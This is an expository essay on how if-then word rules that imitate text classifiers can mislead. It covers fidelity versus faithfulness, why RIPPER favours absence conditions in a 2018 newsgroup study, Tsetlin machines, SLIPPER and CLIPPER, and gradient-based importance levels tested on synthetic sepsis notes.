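# Word-presence and word-absence conditions in rules that explain text classifiers, and how they can mislead

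## Rules about words as explanations of text classifiers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Many are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights learned from examples. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built from language models as widely used in spam filtering, content moderation and sentiment analysis. Such a classifier returns a category label without a reason for it.

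One way to explain a network's classifications is to write if-then rules that give the same answers as the network. For example, a rule might assign a text to the electronics category if it contains "circuit" and does not contain "medication". Such a rule is easy to read, but it is much less obvious what a reader can conclude from it about the network, especially from the condition about the missing word.

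A classifier with high accuracy still needs an explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. For the post inspected, it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts and, by an accident of the collection, 99% of those were in the atheism class.

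### How text reaches a classifier

Neural networks operate on numbers, so a text classifier that uses one must first convert the text into numbers. The two common ways of doing this treat missing words very differently.

A bag of words represents a text as a vector, a long list of numbers with one entry for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Each entry records how often that word occurs in the text, or simply whether it occurs. The vector does not record the order of the words. *Feature extraction*, a guide to the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?", which produce identical vectors. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well preserves some of the order but makes the vocabulary much larger.

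Nearly all entries in the vector are 0. By scikit-learn's estimate, 10,000 short texts such as emails contain about 100,000 different words, while any one text uses 100 to 1,000, so at least 99,000 entries in each vector are 0.

Many classifiers use a weighted version called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words:

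idf(t) = log((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here n is the number of texts in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain the word t. Since df(t) cannot exceed n, the factor is never below 1. A TF-IDF entry is therefore 0 exactly when the word is missing from the text.

Language models instead split the text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. A text of five tokens becomes a sequence of five embeddings. If "medication" is not among the five tokens, the input has no entry for it, not even a zero.

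With a bag of words, "medication = 0" refers to a number in the network's input, so an experimenter can change the 0 to a 1 and run the network again. If the network takes token embeddings instead, the condition is still true of the text but does not refer to anything in the network's input. To test the word's effect, the experimenter must choose where in the sentence to put it, and different positions may give different results.

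A bag-of-words model can still perform almost as well as a neural network on some tasks. *Baszta* (2026) compares a fine-tuned transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a simple bag-of-words model that also counts short strings of letters. Both sort Polish texts by safety category. The simple model scored 0.868 on validation data and the transformer 0.911. On a separate test set, they scored only 0.462 and 0.496. For a task like this, the presence of particular words and letter strings accounts for much of the performance, so rules about words have a fair chance of imitating the network.

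### Conditions, rules and rule lists

A word condition tests whether one word or short phrase occurs in the input text. A presence condition holds when the word occurs, and an absence condition, written "word = 0" or "NOT word", holds when it does not. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) formally defines both for TF-IDF input, where a word is present when its entry is above 0 and absent when its entry equals 0. The paper studies Anchors, a method that looks for a few words whose presence is enough to keep a prediction the same. Some rules also give a word an importance level, a coarse score for how strongly it pushes the output up or down.

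A rule has an IF part, made of one or more conditions, and a THEN part, which names a category. When AND joins the conditions, the IF part is a conjunction, which holds only if every condition holds. Lopardo and colleagues use the toy example of a classifier that labels a review positive when it contains both "very" and "good". If each condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, the value of the conjunction is their product.

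A rule list is an ordered set of rules in which each rule fires only if all the earlier ones failed (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018, *RuleMatrix*). A rule's coverage is the number or share of texts to which it applies.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers the output for a single text, while a global one is meant to describe the whole classifier. LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, is local. It deletes words from one text at random, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model takes a vector of present and absent words as input, even if the classifier itself uses embeddings. A 0 means that LIME deleted the word from this text. LIME does not test words that the text never contained.

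Generalizing from local explanations to a global one is risky. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines a film review in which the word "memorable" had an importance score of 0.48 towards a positive verdict. The natural generalization, that all words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more, covers 1.6% of the words in the data and is correct for 3.1% of those. To make it correct about 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to lower the bound to -0.01, which tells us very little about how the classifier treats these words.

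A ranked list of important words is easier to produce than a set of rules, but the usual argument for rules is that a ranked list does not show how words combine. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) make this argument in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* for the rules they drew from a classifier of newsgroup posts. "Battery" may point to electronics in most texts but not in a text that also mentions medication. A ranking can put both words near the top without showing this interaction, while a rule with two conditions shows it directly.

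Conditions on the presence or absence of single words cannot explain how a text classifier responds to word order. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example for images, in which no list of present and absent image patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro.

### A worked example

Suppose a small network sorts texts into electronics, medicine, cryptography and space. Its input is a bag of words that marks each vocabulary word as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and only six of these words matter here.

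| Text | battery | circuit | doctor | key | medication | orbit | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The circuit drains the battery." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | electronics |
| B: "The doctor checked the medication and the pacemaker battery." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | medicine |
| C: "The key decrypts the message." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | cryptography |

Someone who sees only this table could write a list of two rules, with an ELSE line for whatever is left over:

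- Battery rule: IF battery = 1 AND medication = 0 THEN electronics
- Key rule: ELSE IF key = 1 THEN cryptography
- ELSE medicine

The battery rule covers text A but not text B, which contains "medication" as well as "battery". The key rule covers text C, so each rule has a coverage of one text in three, and text B is handled by the ELSE line.

The list is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. Ming and colleagues measure how good the imitation is by its fidelity, the share of texts on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Here they agree on all three texts, A, B and C, so fidelity is 3/3 = 1.

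Without "medication = 0", the battery rule covers both A and B and outputs electronics for both. This disagrees with the network on B, so fidelity drops to 2/3. The absence condition is in the list because it removes that one disagreement. The calculation used only the network's outputs, nothing from inside the network.

The order of the rules also matters. "The key fob needs a new battery" satisfies the conditions of both rules, but the list outputs electronics because the battery rule comes first. The key rule therefore has an unwritten condition that "battery" is absent or "medication" is present. Any rule list longer than one line contains unwritten conditions like this.

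Fidelity also depends on the texts used to calculate it. If we add "The satellite left its orbit", which the network assigns to space, the list outputs medicine because it has no rule for space. Fidelity falls to 3/4, although neither the list nor the network has changed. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports the same dependence for local surrogates. In its experiments, a surrogate agreed with its target better far from the case being explained than near it. Most of the sampled cases were far away, so average agreement could be high even when the surrogate matched poorly at the case being explained.

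A surrogate can match the network closely and still be inaccurate. If text B really came from an electronics forum, the network has misclassified it, and a good surrogate repeats the mistake. *Faithful to What?* (2025) shows a similar gap when the output is a number instead of a category. Some linear surrogates followed a network closely but predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

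### Three claims that a rule can make

A reader could interpret the battery rule in three ways. It may be a prediction that the network outputs electronics when "battery" occurs and "medication" does not. It may be a causal claim that the network output electronics for text A because "battery" was there and "medication" was not. Or it may be a claim about mechanism, that the network carries out this same test somewhere in its computation.

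Fidelity bears on prediction alone. Since the network in the example is invented, its whole computation can go on the page. It adds up four scores and outputs the category with the highest:

- electronics = 3 × circuit
- medicine = 3 × doctor
- cryptography = 3 × key
- space = 3 × orbit + 1

For text A the scores are 3, 0, 0 and 1, and electronics wins. Deleting "battery" from the text doesn't change the scores, and neither does adding "medication". Neither condition of the battery rule affected the output, so the claim about causes is false. The claim about mechanism is also false, because neither word figures in any of the four sums. The output depends on "circuit". Without that word the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1 and the network outputs space, but the rule list still outputs electronics.

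The list succeeded because "battery" without "medication" happened to occur with "circuit" in these texts. Such correlations can also mislead on far more serious questions than newsgroup topics. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead about which inputs a classifier uses. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. Their explanation of it mentioned neither, and instead cited factors such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules.

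Perfect fidelity in such results means agreement on the texts or cases in the data. Agreement on every possible text, including Text A with "medication" added, would be much stronger, because a surrogate that matched the network everywhere would get the effect of every insertion and deletion right. Nobody can check every text, and an ordinary collection may lack the altered texts that would expose the battery rule.

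Even a rule that always agrees with the network might not describe how the network works, since two programs can compute the same function by different steps. Suppose the medicine score in the example is changed to 3 × doctor + 4 × medication. The outputs for A, B and C stay the same, but adding "medication" to text A would now flip its output, because medicine would score 4 against 3 for electronics. The absence of "medication" is therefore a real condition of the electronics verdict. Yet the network still has no test for absence. In text A the word contributes 4 × 0 = 0 to the medicine score, and the network then compares four sums. The condition "medication = 0" correctly identifies a change that would alter the output, but it doesn't describe a step in the computation.

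Measurements on real networks also show that a good predictor of a model's output can be a poor guide to what causes it, although the best figures compare language models with one another, not with rules. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes/no questions about short passages, deleted single words, and recorded how far each model's leaning towards yes or no moved. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.719 between the leanings but only 0.168 between the shifts caused by deletions. Part of the first figure arises simply because both models favour the right answer. When whole sentences were deleted instead, the gap mostly closed once Chlenski and colleagues analysed the yes questions and the no questions separately. A rule list can also get much of its fidelity from easy texts, which is another reason for caution about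 high agreement.

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches a classifier's output. How well it matches the causes of that output is usually called faithfulness, but the terms are used loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses "Output Faithfulness" for the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the network's, which is fidelity in the terms used here. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace part of the confusion to an assumption behind much of the research, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, fidelity would be good evidence of faithfulness. The battery rule is a counterexample to the assumption, at least for any finite set of texts.

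Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. The example supports their view. Deleting "key" from text C changes the network's output from cryptography to space, and "key" appears in the sum for cryptography, so the condition "key = 1" holds up on all three readings. A battery rule in the same list has the same perfect fidelity but holds up on only one.

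## How rule learners come to use absent words

The condition "medication = 0" in the battery rule comes from a real rule list, which Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans published in 2018 to explain a neural network that sorted newsgroup posts. Just over half of the conditions in that list require a word to be missing. They concluded that the network works partly by elimination. But the algorithm that generated the rules favours absence conditions for reasons unrelated to how the network works, and it would probably have produced many of them even if the network did not use elimination.

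### The 2018 newsgroup study

The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. Sushil and colleagues kept four science groups: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. Each group had about 535 posts for training, 60 for tuning and 395 for testing. The researchers removed headers, signatures, quoted passages and very common words, then turned each post into a TF-IDF vector with 30,346 entries.

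The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each and a softmax output layer, which converts the four category scores into probabilities. Its average F-score on the test posts, with the four categories weighted equally, was 0.82. An F-score combines precision (the share of posts assigned to a category that belong there) with recall (the share of the category's posts that the classifier finds).

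To prepare the data for the rule learner, Sushil and colleagues computed the saliency of every word in every test post:

saliency of word k = ∂(output for the predicted category) / ∂(input for word k)

A positive saliency means that a slightly higher input value for the word would raise the output. They multiplied each saliency by the word's TF-IDF value and kept only the sign of the product. A word that was present in a post got the value 1 if it pushed the output up and -1 if it pushed the output down. A value of 0 could mean that the word was missing or that its gradient was exactly zero. They found a zero gradient for only one word in one post, and that word is not in the rules, so 0 in these rules always means that the word is missing.

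In this coding, a missing word has a TF-IDF value of 0, so its product with the gradient is 0 whatever the gradient was. The coded data therefore do not show how the network would respond to a word that the post lacks. The network can influence a condition like "medication = 0" only through the choice of vocabulary, which Sushil and colleagues cut to the 1,000 most informative words, and through the category labels that the rules have to reproduce.

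The rule learner was RIPPER-k, in the version included in the machine-learning package Weka. It handled one category at a time. For electronics, each post counted as either "electronics" or "others", depending on the network's output.

Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER-k with 50 random seeds and many values for the minimum number of posts that a rule must cover. The scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 10% for space and 18% for medicine. They kept the best-scoring list for each category, reasoning that if the rules fit poorly, nobody could tell whether an odd rule came from RIPPER-k or from the network. The selected lists had an average fidelity of 0.80, measured as an F-score against the network's outputs. Precision was 0.95, but recall was 0.69, so the rules missed almost a third of the network's assignments.

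The 0.80 is probably also somewhat inflated, because Sushil and colleagues seem to have measured fidelity on the same posts they used to build the rules. The counts printed beside the electronics rules add up to 1,579 posts, about the size of the test set, and they reproduce the reported precision (264 of 298) and recall (264 of 411) for that category. Measuring fidelity this way is reasonable for describing the network's outputs on those posts, but it doesn't show how well the rules would imitate the network on new posts.

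### The nine-condition rule

The electronics list has fifteen rules and a final ELSE line. Many of the rules are what anyone would expect. "Circuit = 1" covers 32 posts and "battery = 1" covers 23, all of which the network assigned to electronics. The fourth rule is much stranger. It assigns a post to electronics if "used" is present and all of these eight words are missing:

- "people"
- "key"
- "don" (left over from splitting "don't")
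- "use"
- "edu"
- "medication"
- "concept"
- "did"

The rule covers 43 posts, and the network assigned 36 of them to electronics.

Sushil and colleagues explain two of the eight absences, saying that the absence of "medication" rules out medicine and the absence of "key" rules out cryptography. They don't explain the other six. Among those, "edu" probably comes from university addresses, and "did" and "don" could turn up in a post about anything.

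"Use" is the hardest word to make sense of. The first rule in the list requires "use" to be present with the value 1, meaning that the word pushed the network towards electronics, and that rule is right for 24 posts out of 24. The twelfth rule also requires "use" to be present, so reading "use = 0" as a sign of electronics would contradict both rules. The order of the list probably explains this. The first rule has already removed 24 electronics posts that contain "use", and among the remaining posts the word may well be more common outside electronics.

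In the whole electronics list, 21 of the 40 conditions are absences. The five rules that contain them are right for 101 of 124 posts (81%), compared with 163 of 174 (94%) for the other ten rules. The space list has only 2 absences among its 23 conditions. Words like "orbit", "nasa" and "shuttle" identify the space posts largely on their own, whereas electronics posts are harder to tell apart from the rest.

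### Why absence conditions win

In *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, Cohen (1995) describes how RIPPER builds a rule. The algorithm first randomly puts two thirds of the texts in a growing set and the rest in a pruning set. It then starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so covers every text, and adds one condition at a time. According to Pentaho's documentation, the Weka version tries every possible value of every attribute. In the 2018 study, each word could have the value 0 (absent), so the program considered an absence condition for each of the 1,000 words at every step.

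It adds the condition with the highest information gain. Cohen and Singer (1999), in *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

gain = p × [log₂(p / (p + n)) − log₂(P / (P + N))]

Here P and N are the numbers of target texts and other texts that the rule covers before the new condition, and p and n are the numbers afterwards. The part in square brackets measures how much the condition raises the share of target texts. The formula multiplies this by p, so a condition scores higher if it keeps many target texts.

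That multiplication helps absence conditions. Most words are missing from most texts, so requiring a word to be missing usually costs very few target texts. Suppose that a rule covers 100 electronics posts and 100 others, and compare two possible conditions:

| Condition | Electronics posts left | Other posts left | Share of electronics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key = 0 | 98 | 60 | 62% | 98 × (−0.689 + 1) ≈ 30.5 |
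| circuit = 1 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 × (0 + 1) = 20 |

"Circuit = 1" is a perfect rule on its own, but RIPPER adds "key = 0" because keeping 98 posts outweighs its much smaller improvement in purity. The next step can easily go the same way. If adding "medication = 0" leaves 97 electronics posts and 35 others, its gain is about 23.7. The gain for "circuit = 1" is now only 13.8, assuming that none of its 20 posts contains "key", so RIPPER adds "medication = 0" and the rule then consists of two absence conditions.

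The advantage depends on the starting numbers. With one category against three, a more realistic start is 100 electronics posts and 300 others. If "key" is common only in cryptography, "key = 0" might remove 40 of the 300, for a gain of 12.8. The learner would now choose "circuit = 1", which has a gain of 40. It would choose an absence condition at this stage only if the word were common in several of the rival categories. For example, if a word appears in 135 of the 300 other posts and only 10 of the electronics posts, its absence condition has a gain of about 44.8. "People" may be such a word, since it comes first in the nine-condition rule. "Key" and "medication" come later, when the rule already covers a larger share of electronics posts.

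Absence conditions have their greatest advantage when a rule is almost finished. RIPPER keeps adding conditions until the rule covers no non-target texts in the growing set or no condition produces a gain. Suppose the rule covers 40 target texts and one non-target text. Removing the non-target text without losing any target text has a gain of 40 × log₂(41/40), about 1.4, and no condition can do better. A presence condition can match this only if all 40 target texts share a word that the non-target text lacks, whereas an absence condition needs only a word that appears in the non-target text and in none of the 40. A text has many different words, so there will often be dozens of candidates with exactly the same gain, whether or not they are meaningful.

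The published lists contain what looks like an example of this. Sushil and colleagues chose their 1,000 words in two ways and printed the rules for both. The first cryptography rule requires "clipper" to be present and, depending on the vocabulary, either "delta" or "moon" to be absent. Each version covers 90 posts, all of them correctly. Clipper was an American encryption chip, but the Delta Clipper was an experimental rocket, so both conditions probably exclude a few posts about the rocket. "Delta = 0" is easy to understand once one knows this, but a reader who saw only "moon = 0" might wonder why that word would count against cryptography.

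RIPPER removes some accidental conditions by pruning. After growing a rule, it tries deleting conditions from the end and checks the result on the pruning set, using the score (p − n) / (p + n) in Cohen's improved version. A deletion can only remove a run of final conditions, so an unhelpful condition stays if a useful one follows it. Pruning also stops when no deletion improves the score, so a condition can survive if it makes no difference on the pruning texts.

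### Absences that the rules leave unwritten

When RIPPER finishes a rule, it removes the texts that the rule covers and starts on the next one. This step produces the "else if" in a rule list, which adds unwritten conditions to the later rules. "Battery = 1" is the sixth electronics rule in the 2018 study. It applies only if "circuit" and "electronics" are both absent, because either word would have triggered an earlier rule, and only if none of the other three earlier rules matches. Its record of 23 out of 23 comes from the posts left at that point, so it does not show how the rule performs on posts that contain both "battery" and "circuit".

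The ELSE line consists entirely of such conditions. In the electronics list, 1,281 posts reach it because they fail all fifteen rules, and it labels them "others". The network had assigned 147 of these posts to electronics, and the list contains no rule that explains why. They make up 36% of all the posts the network assigned to electronics.

The problem is worse with a single list for several categories. Cohen's algorithm goes through the categories from the rarest to the most common and makes the last one the default, so the most common category has no rules, and a text is assigned to it only when no other rule applies. Sushil and colleagues mention this limitation and built a separate list for each category, partly so that readers would not have to work through the rules for other categories first, but each list still has unwritten conditions.

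### The inference to an elimination strategy

From the nine-condition rule, Sushil and colleagues conclude that the model "uses an elimination strategy" together with words that are relevant to the category. The argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. The rule gives the same answer as the network for 36 of 43 posts.
2. The rule requires "medication" and "key" to be missing.
3. "Medication" is typical of medicine and "key" of cryptography, so their absence makes those two categories less likely.
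4. If a condition is in the rule, the network relies on it.

These steps would imply that the network rules out medicine and cryptography on its way to predicting electronics. Steps 1 and 2 are facts about the rule. Step 3 is plausible, and the cryptography list supports the part about "key", because a rule that requires "key" to be present and "care" to be absent is right for 49 of 54 posts. Step 4 is the weak one. The conclusion needs it, but Sushil and colleagues do not state it, and the way RIPPER selects conditions gives no reason to believe it. RIPPER adds a condition to a rule because it separates two groups of labels, whether or not the network uses the word.

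The 2018 study contains a good test of step 4, although Sushil and colleagues ran it for another purpose. To see which patterns the network might be expected to learn, they also fitted rules to the true categories of the training posts, without using the network. If absence conditions came from the way the network works, they should be rarer in these rules.

Absences make up 22 of the 34 conditions in that electronics list, a larger share than in the list for the network. Eight of the eleven rules require "people" to be missing, and five require "space" to be missing. The pattern came from the posts and from RIPPER, since no network was involved in this case, yet one rule requires both "encryption" and "med" to be missing, just as if a network had eliminated cryptography and medicine.

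This doesn't prove that the network ignores missing words, because it learned from the same labels and could have picked up the same pattern. The rules would look much the same whether or not the network uses missing words, so they are weak evidence for either view.

Sushil and colleagues also checked whether other good runs had produced the same rules. They took every rule list that scored within 1% of the best one and compared it with the list they had selected:

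| Category | Rules that match exactly | Posts classified the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 79% | 97% |
| Medicine | 63% | 96% |
| Electronics | 52% | 94% |
| Cryptography | 50% | 97% |

For cryptography, half of the rules can change while the output stays the same for 97% of posts. If different conditions imitate the network about equally well, we can't tell from a good imitation which of them the network uses.

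The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because two long rules count as different even if they differ in only one condition. Agreement is also easy when most posts belong to "others". The selected cryptography list assigns only 268 of the 1,579 posts to cryptography, so a disagreement on 3% of posts, or about 47, is not negligible. Even so, these lists are too unstable to support strong conclusions from one condition in one rule.

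The nine-condition rule has a counterpart in the list that Sushil and colleagues built with the other vocabulary. Both rules require "used" to be present and "people" to be absent, but they share no other conditions. Instead of "key", "medication" and the rest, the counterpart requires the absence of "way", "clipper", "space", "good", "fairly" and "drug". It is right for 38 of 48 posts. Part of the difference between the rules could be because the same words may not have been available to RIPPER in both vocabularies.

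This comparison also suggests the best defense of Sushil and colleagues' claim about elimination. The individual words changed, but both rules exclude a medical word ("medication" or "drug") and a cryptographic one ("key" or "clipper"). The claim may mean only that the network chooses electronics when there is no sign of a rival category, with "medication" and "drug" as interchangeable signs of medicine.

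The network's design makes this quite plausible. In a softmax layer, the probability of electronics is:

exp(electronics score) / (sum of exp(score) over all four categories)

Any word that raises the medicine score lowers the probability of electronics, unless it also raises the electronics score. The word's absence can therefore affect whether a text is classified as electronics, as the absence of "medication" did in the invented network, where that word counted toward the medicine score.

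Sushil and colleagues are probably right that the network eliminates rival categories in this weak sense, but so does every classifier that compares scores, and we don't need rules to know that. The rules would be informative if they reliably showed which missing words mattered, but they don't. The reply also doesn't explain "did", "concept" and "use", none of which is an obvious sign of a rival category. Sushil and colleagues had the trained network, so they could have added "medication" to the 43 posts and looked at what changed, but they report no such experiment.

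When they recoded the training posts with the network's gradients and fitted rules to the true categories again, the F-score also rose by 2%, so the gradients seem to carry useful information. But a missing word has the value 0 with or without the gradients, so the recoding adds information only about words that are present.

### Classifiers that are themselves made of rules

The rules discussed so far imitate a separate network. Some classifiers are themselves made of rules, and in these a condition about a missing word can accurately describe a step in the computation.

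The Tsetlin machine is one rule learner that can use absent words. Berge, Granmo and colleagues applied it to text, including medical text, in *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* (2018). The machine has two literals for each word in its vocabulary. One is true if the word is present, and the other, the negated literal, is true if the word is absent. A clause is a conjunction of some of these literals. During training, a small automaton for each literal in each clause determines whether the clause includes that literal. Each clause that holds for a text votes for or against a category, and the machine adds up the votes.

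Suppose that a machine has two clauses that vote for electronics:

- circuit AND NOT medication
- battery AND NOT doctor

"The circuit drains the battery" satisfies both clauses and receives two votes. If we add "medication" to the text, the first clause fails and only one vote is left. The machine tests for the absence of "medication" directly, so we don't need to infer this from its outputs. But the verdict may still be electronics, because one vote may be enough, so a condition can be part of the computation without being decisive for a particular text.

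An exact rule also does not explain why the condition is there. Training can put "NOT medication" into a clause because of an accident in the training texts, just as RIPPER can. That accident then affects the classifier itself, whereas an accident in a surrogate's rule may affect only the surrogate.

Negated literals are also numerous. A text lacks nearly all the words in the vocabulary, so nearly all the negated literals are true of it. *The Sparse Tsetlin Machine* (2024) restricts training to "active" literals, those that contribute to the representation of the current data. This greatly reduced the memory and computing time needed to handle so many literals, and accuracy remained competitive.

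People still need a summary to understand a machine with many clauses. Yadav (2022), in *Interpretable Architectures and Algorithms for Natural Language Processing*, counts how often words occur in the clauses to interpret Tsetlin machines that identify the sense of an ambiguous word. These counts are convenient but, like a ranked list, they don't show how the clauses combine words.

### Rule learners that test only for presence

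The designer of a rule learner can also choose not to allow written absence conditions, and RIPPER has been used both with and without them. The text version that Cohen (1996) used in *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail* let a rule test whether a word appeared in part of a message or was absent from it. Three years later, Cohen and Singer normally switched the absence tests off. They wrote that these would be simple to include but that there were "some formal reasons for being wary of using them".

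Their results for both settings on collections of news stories show what difference the absence tests made. In these experiments, the rules themselves were the classifier and were learned from human labels. The table gives the break-even point, which is the value at which precision and recall are equal, and higher is better.

| Collection | Measure | Presence tests only | Absence tests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
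| AP headlines | Average errors per category | 84.56 | 86.00 |
| AP headlines | Recall | 51.43% | 60.12% |
| AP headlines | Precision | 74.46% | 72.26% |
| Reuters-22173, larger version | Break-even point | 0.683 | 0.677 |
| Reuters-22173, smaller version | Break-even point | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Reuters-21578, larger version | Break-even point | 0.689 | 0.696 |
| Reuters-21578, smaller version | Break-even point | 0.819 | 0.820 |

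On the Reuters stories the absence tests made almost no difference. On the AP headlines they helped RIPPER find more of the relevant items, but slightly lowered precision and slightly increased errors overall. The same may or may not hold for rules that imitate a network. Sushil and colleagues did not try using presence conditions alone, but if they could have reached a fidelity of about 0.80 that way, the absences in their lists would look even more like a by-product of RIPPER.

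Banning written absence conditions still leaves the unwritten ones implied by a RIPPER list's "else if" and default. SLIPPER, a later rule learner that Cohen and Singer (1999) introduced in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, has no "else if". Each rule has a positive weight and counts in favour of the target category, except for a single default rule that counts against it. SLIPPER classifies a text by adding up the weights of all the rules that apply, so the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

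A missing word can still change how such a system classifies a text, even when no rule tests for its absence. Suppose the default has a weight of -0.8, "circuit = 1" has 1.5 and "voltage = 1" has 0.6. A text that contains "voltage" but not "circuit" scores -0.2, so SLIPPER does not assign it to electronics. If the text also contained "circuit", it would score 1.3 and SLIPPER would assign it to electronics. SLIPPER was also a good learner for its time, with lower error rates than RIPPER on 20 of 32 benchmark problems.

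Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, keep SLIPPER's system of weighted rules but have a language model write the rules. Their program, CLIPPER, gives the model a sample of labelled examples and prompts it to write one rule as a short Python function. It then scores the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far do not explain, and prompts the model for another rule.

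For text, SLIPPER can test only whether a word is present. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave CLIPPER the same sets of words and told the model to write only presence conditions. CLIPPER's error averaged 16.4% and SLIPPER's 26.0% across five collections of spam and reviews, with 750 training texts each. Information gain and similar formulas evidently miss many good presence conditions.

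Kumar and colleagues point out that word sets lose negation because they discard word order. A patient note that reads "no chest pain" therefore satisfies "pain = 1". Absence conditions can mislead too, because a note can describe something without using a particular word for it. For example, "pain = 0" holds for a note about a patient in agony if the doctor wrote "discomfort".

Kumar and colleagues believe that CLIPPER does so well on text because the language model has already learned a great deal about words. When they replaced the meaningful names in tables of data with arbitrary ones, its average error with 250 training examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Such knowledge helps a classifier that learns from human labels, but it could be a problem for anyone who used the same method to explain a network. A language model would be unlikely to produce "moon = 0" for cryptography, even if the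 network's output depended on "moon". Its rules might be much easier to believe than RIPPER's, partly because the model had selected conditions that make sense to people.

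## What importance levels in a rule mean

Anyone can check the condition "Moon = 0" by reading the post, puzzling as it may be. But a condition such as "infection = ++" holds only if the word occurs and also pushed the network strongly towards the category the network chose, and nobody can see that push in the text. Even the plain 1 in the 2018 newsgroup rules covers both the word's presence and its influence on the network.

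Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans introduced these importance levels to tie their rules more closely to the network. The levels carry information from inside the network, but that information includes the network's answer, which the rules then appear to predict.

### How a gradient becomes a level

An importance level, like the values in the newsgroup rules, is computed from a word's saliency (the gradient of the predicted category's output) multiplied by the word's input value. In a bag of words, the input value is a single number, and the sign of the product gives 1, -1 or 0.

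A network that reads embeddings needs one more step, because each word has a list of input numbers and a matching list of gradients. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2019), in *Synthetic dataset to explain and evaluate rules learned by RNNs*, tried several ways to reduce these to one score. The best was the dot product, which multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds the results. For an embedding of (0.5, -1.0) and gradients of (0.2, -0.3), the score is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the word pushed the output up.

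They developed this into UNRAVEL, a method for explaining recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. It first appeared in 2020, and Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021), in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*, describe it under a new title. The method has six steps:

1. Run the network on a text and record the predicted category.
2. Compute the importance of every word for that category.
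3. Form skipgrams, which are sequences of words in order with gaps allowed, and give each one the mean importance of its words.
4. Keep the 50 top skipgrams in each text.
5. Replace each score with one of five levels: ++ (high positive), + (low positive), - (low negative), -- (high negative) or 0 (absent).
6. Fit a rule list to these levels, with the network's predictions as the labels.

For the last step, UNRAVEL uses PART, a rule learner that grows part of a decision tree, turns one branch into a rule, removes the texts the rule covers and repeats the process. This produces a rule list like RIPPER's, with the same kind of unwritten conditions.

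Skipgrams preserve some of the word order that single words lose. For example, "No signs of infection found" contains the skipgram "no infection". But the averaging in step 3 can hide the fact that two words' scores have opposite signs. If "no" scores 0.6 and "infection" scores -0.2, then "no infection" scores 0.2 and gets a positive level, even though "infection" counted against the prediction.

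### Sepsis notes with a known labelling rule

Explanations of a network trained on real texts are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what the network has learned. Sushil and colleagues therefore made artificial hospital notes and chose the rule for labelling them. The task was to recognize sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each note contained 17 sentences taken from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records.

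In 50,000 of the notes, one sentence mentions an infection term, such as "pneumonia", "meningitis" or "endocarditis". Six more sentences each cover a different clinical sign: abnormal temperature, abnormal white-cell count, altered mental status, fast heartbeat, fast breathing ("tachypnea") and high blood sugar ("hyperglycemia"). The other ten sentences are filler. Another 20,000 notes are entirely filler.

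A note counts as septic if its infection term is not negated and at least two of its clinical signs are not negated. By this rule, 49% of the notes are septic.

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, in *Rule induction for global explanation of neural classifiers*, report results for four networks of the LSTM type, a common kind of recurrent network. They compare UNRAVEL's rules with rules that they fitted directly to the original input, without gradients:

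| Network | Network's accuracy | Fidelity without gradients | Fidelity with importance levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM size 100, embedding size 100 | 96.54% | 76.10% | 98.90% |
| LSTM size 100, embedding size 50 | 95.50% | 78.17% | 99.46% |
| LSTM size 50, embedding size 100 | 92.00% | 83.89% | 99.97% |
| LSTM size 50, embedding size 50 | 92.43% | 84.96% | 98.26% |

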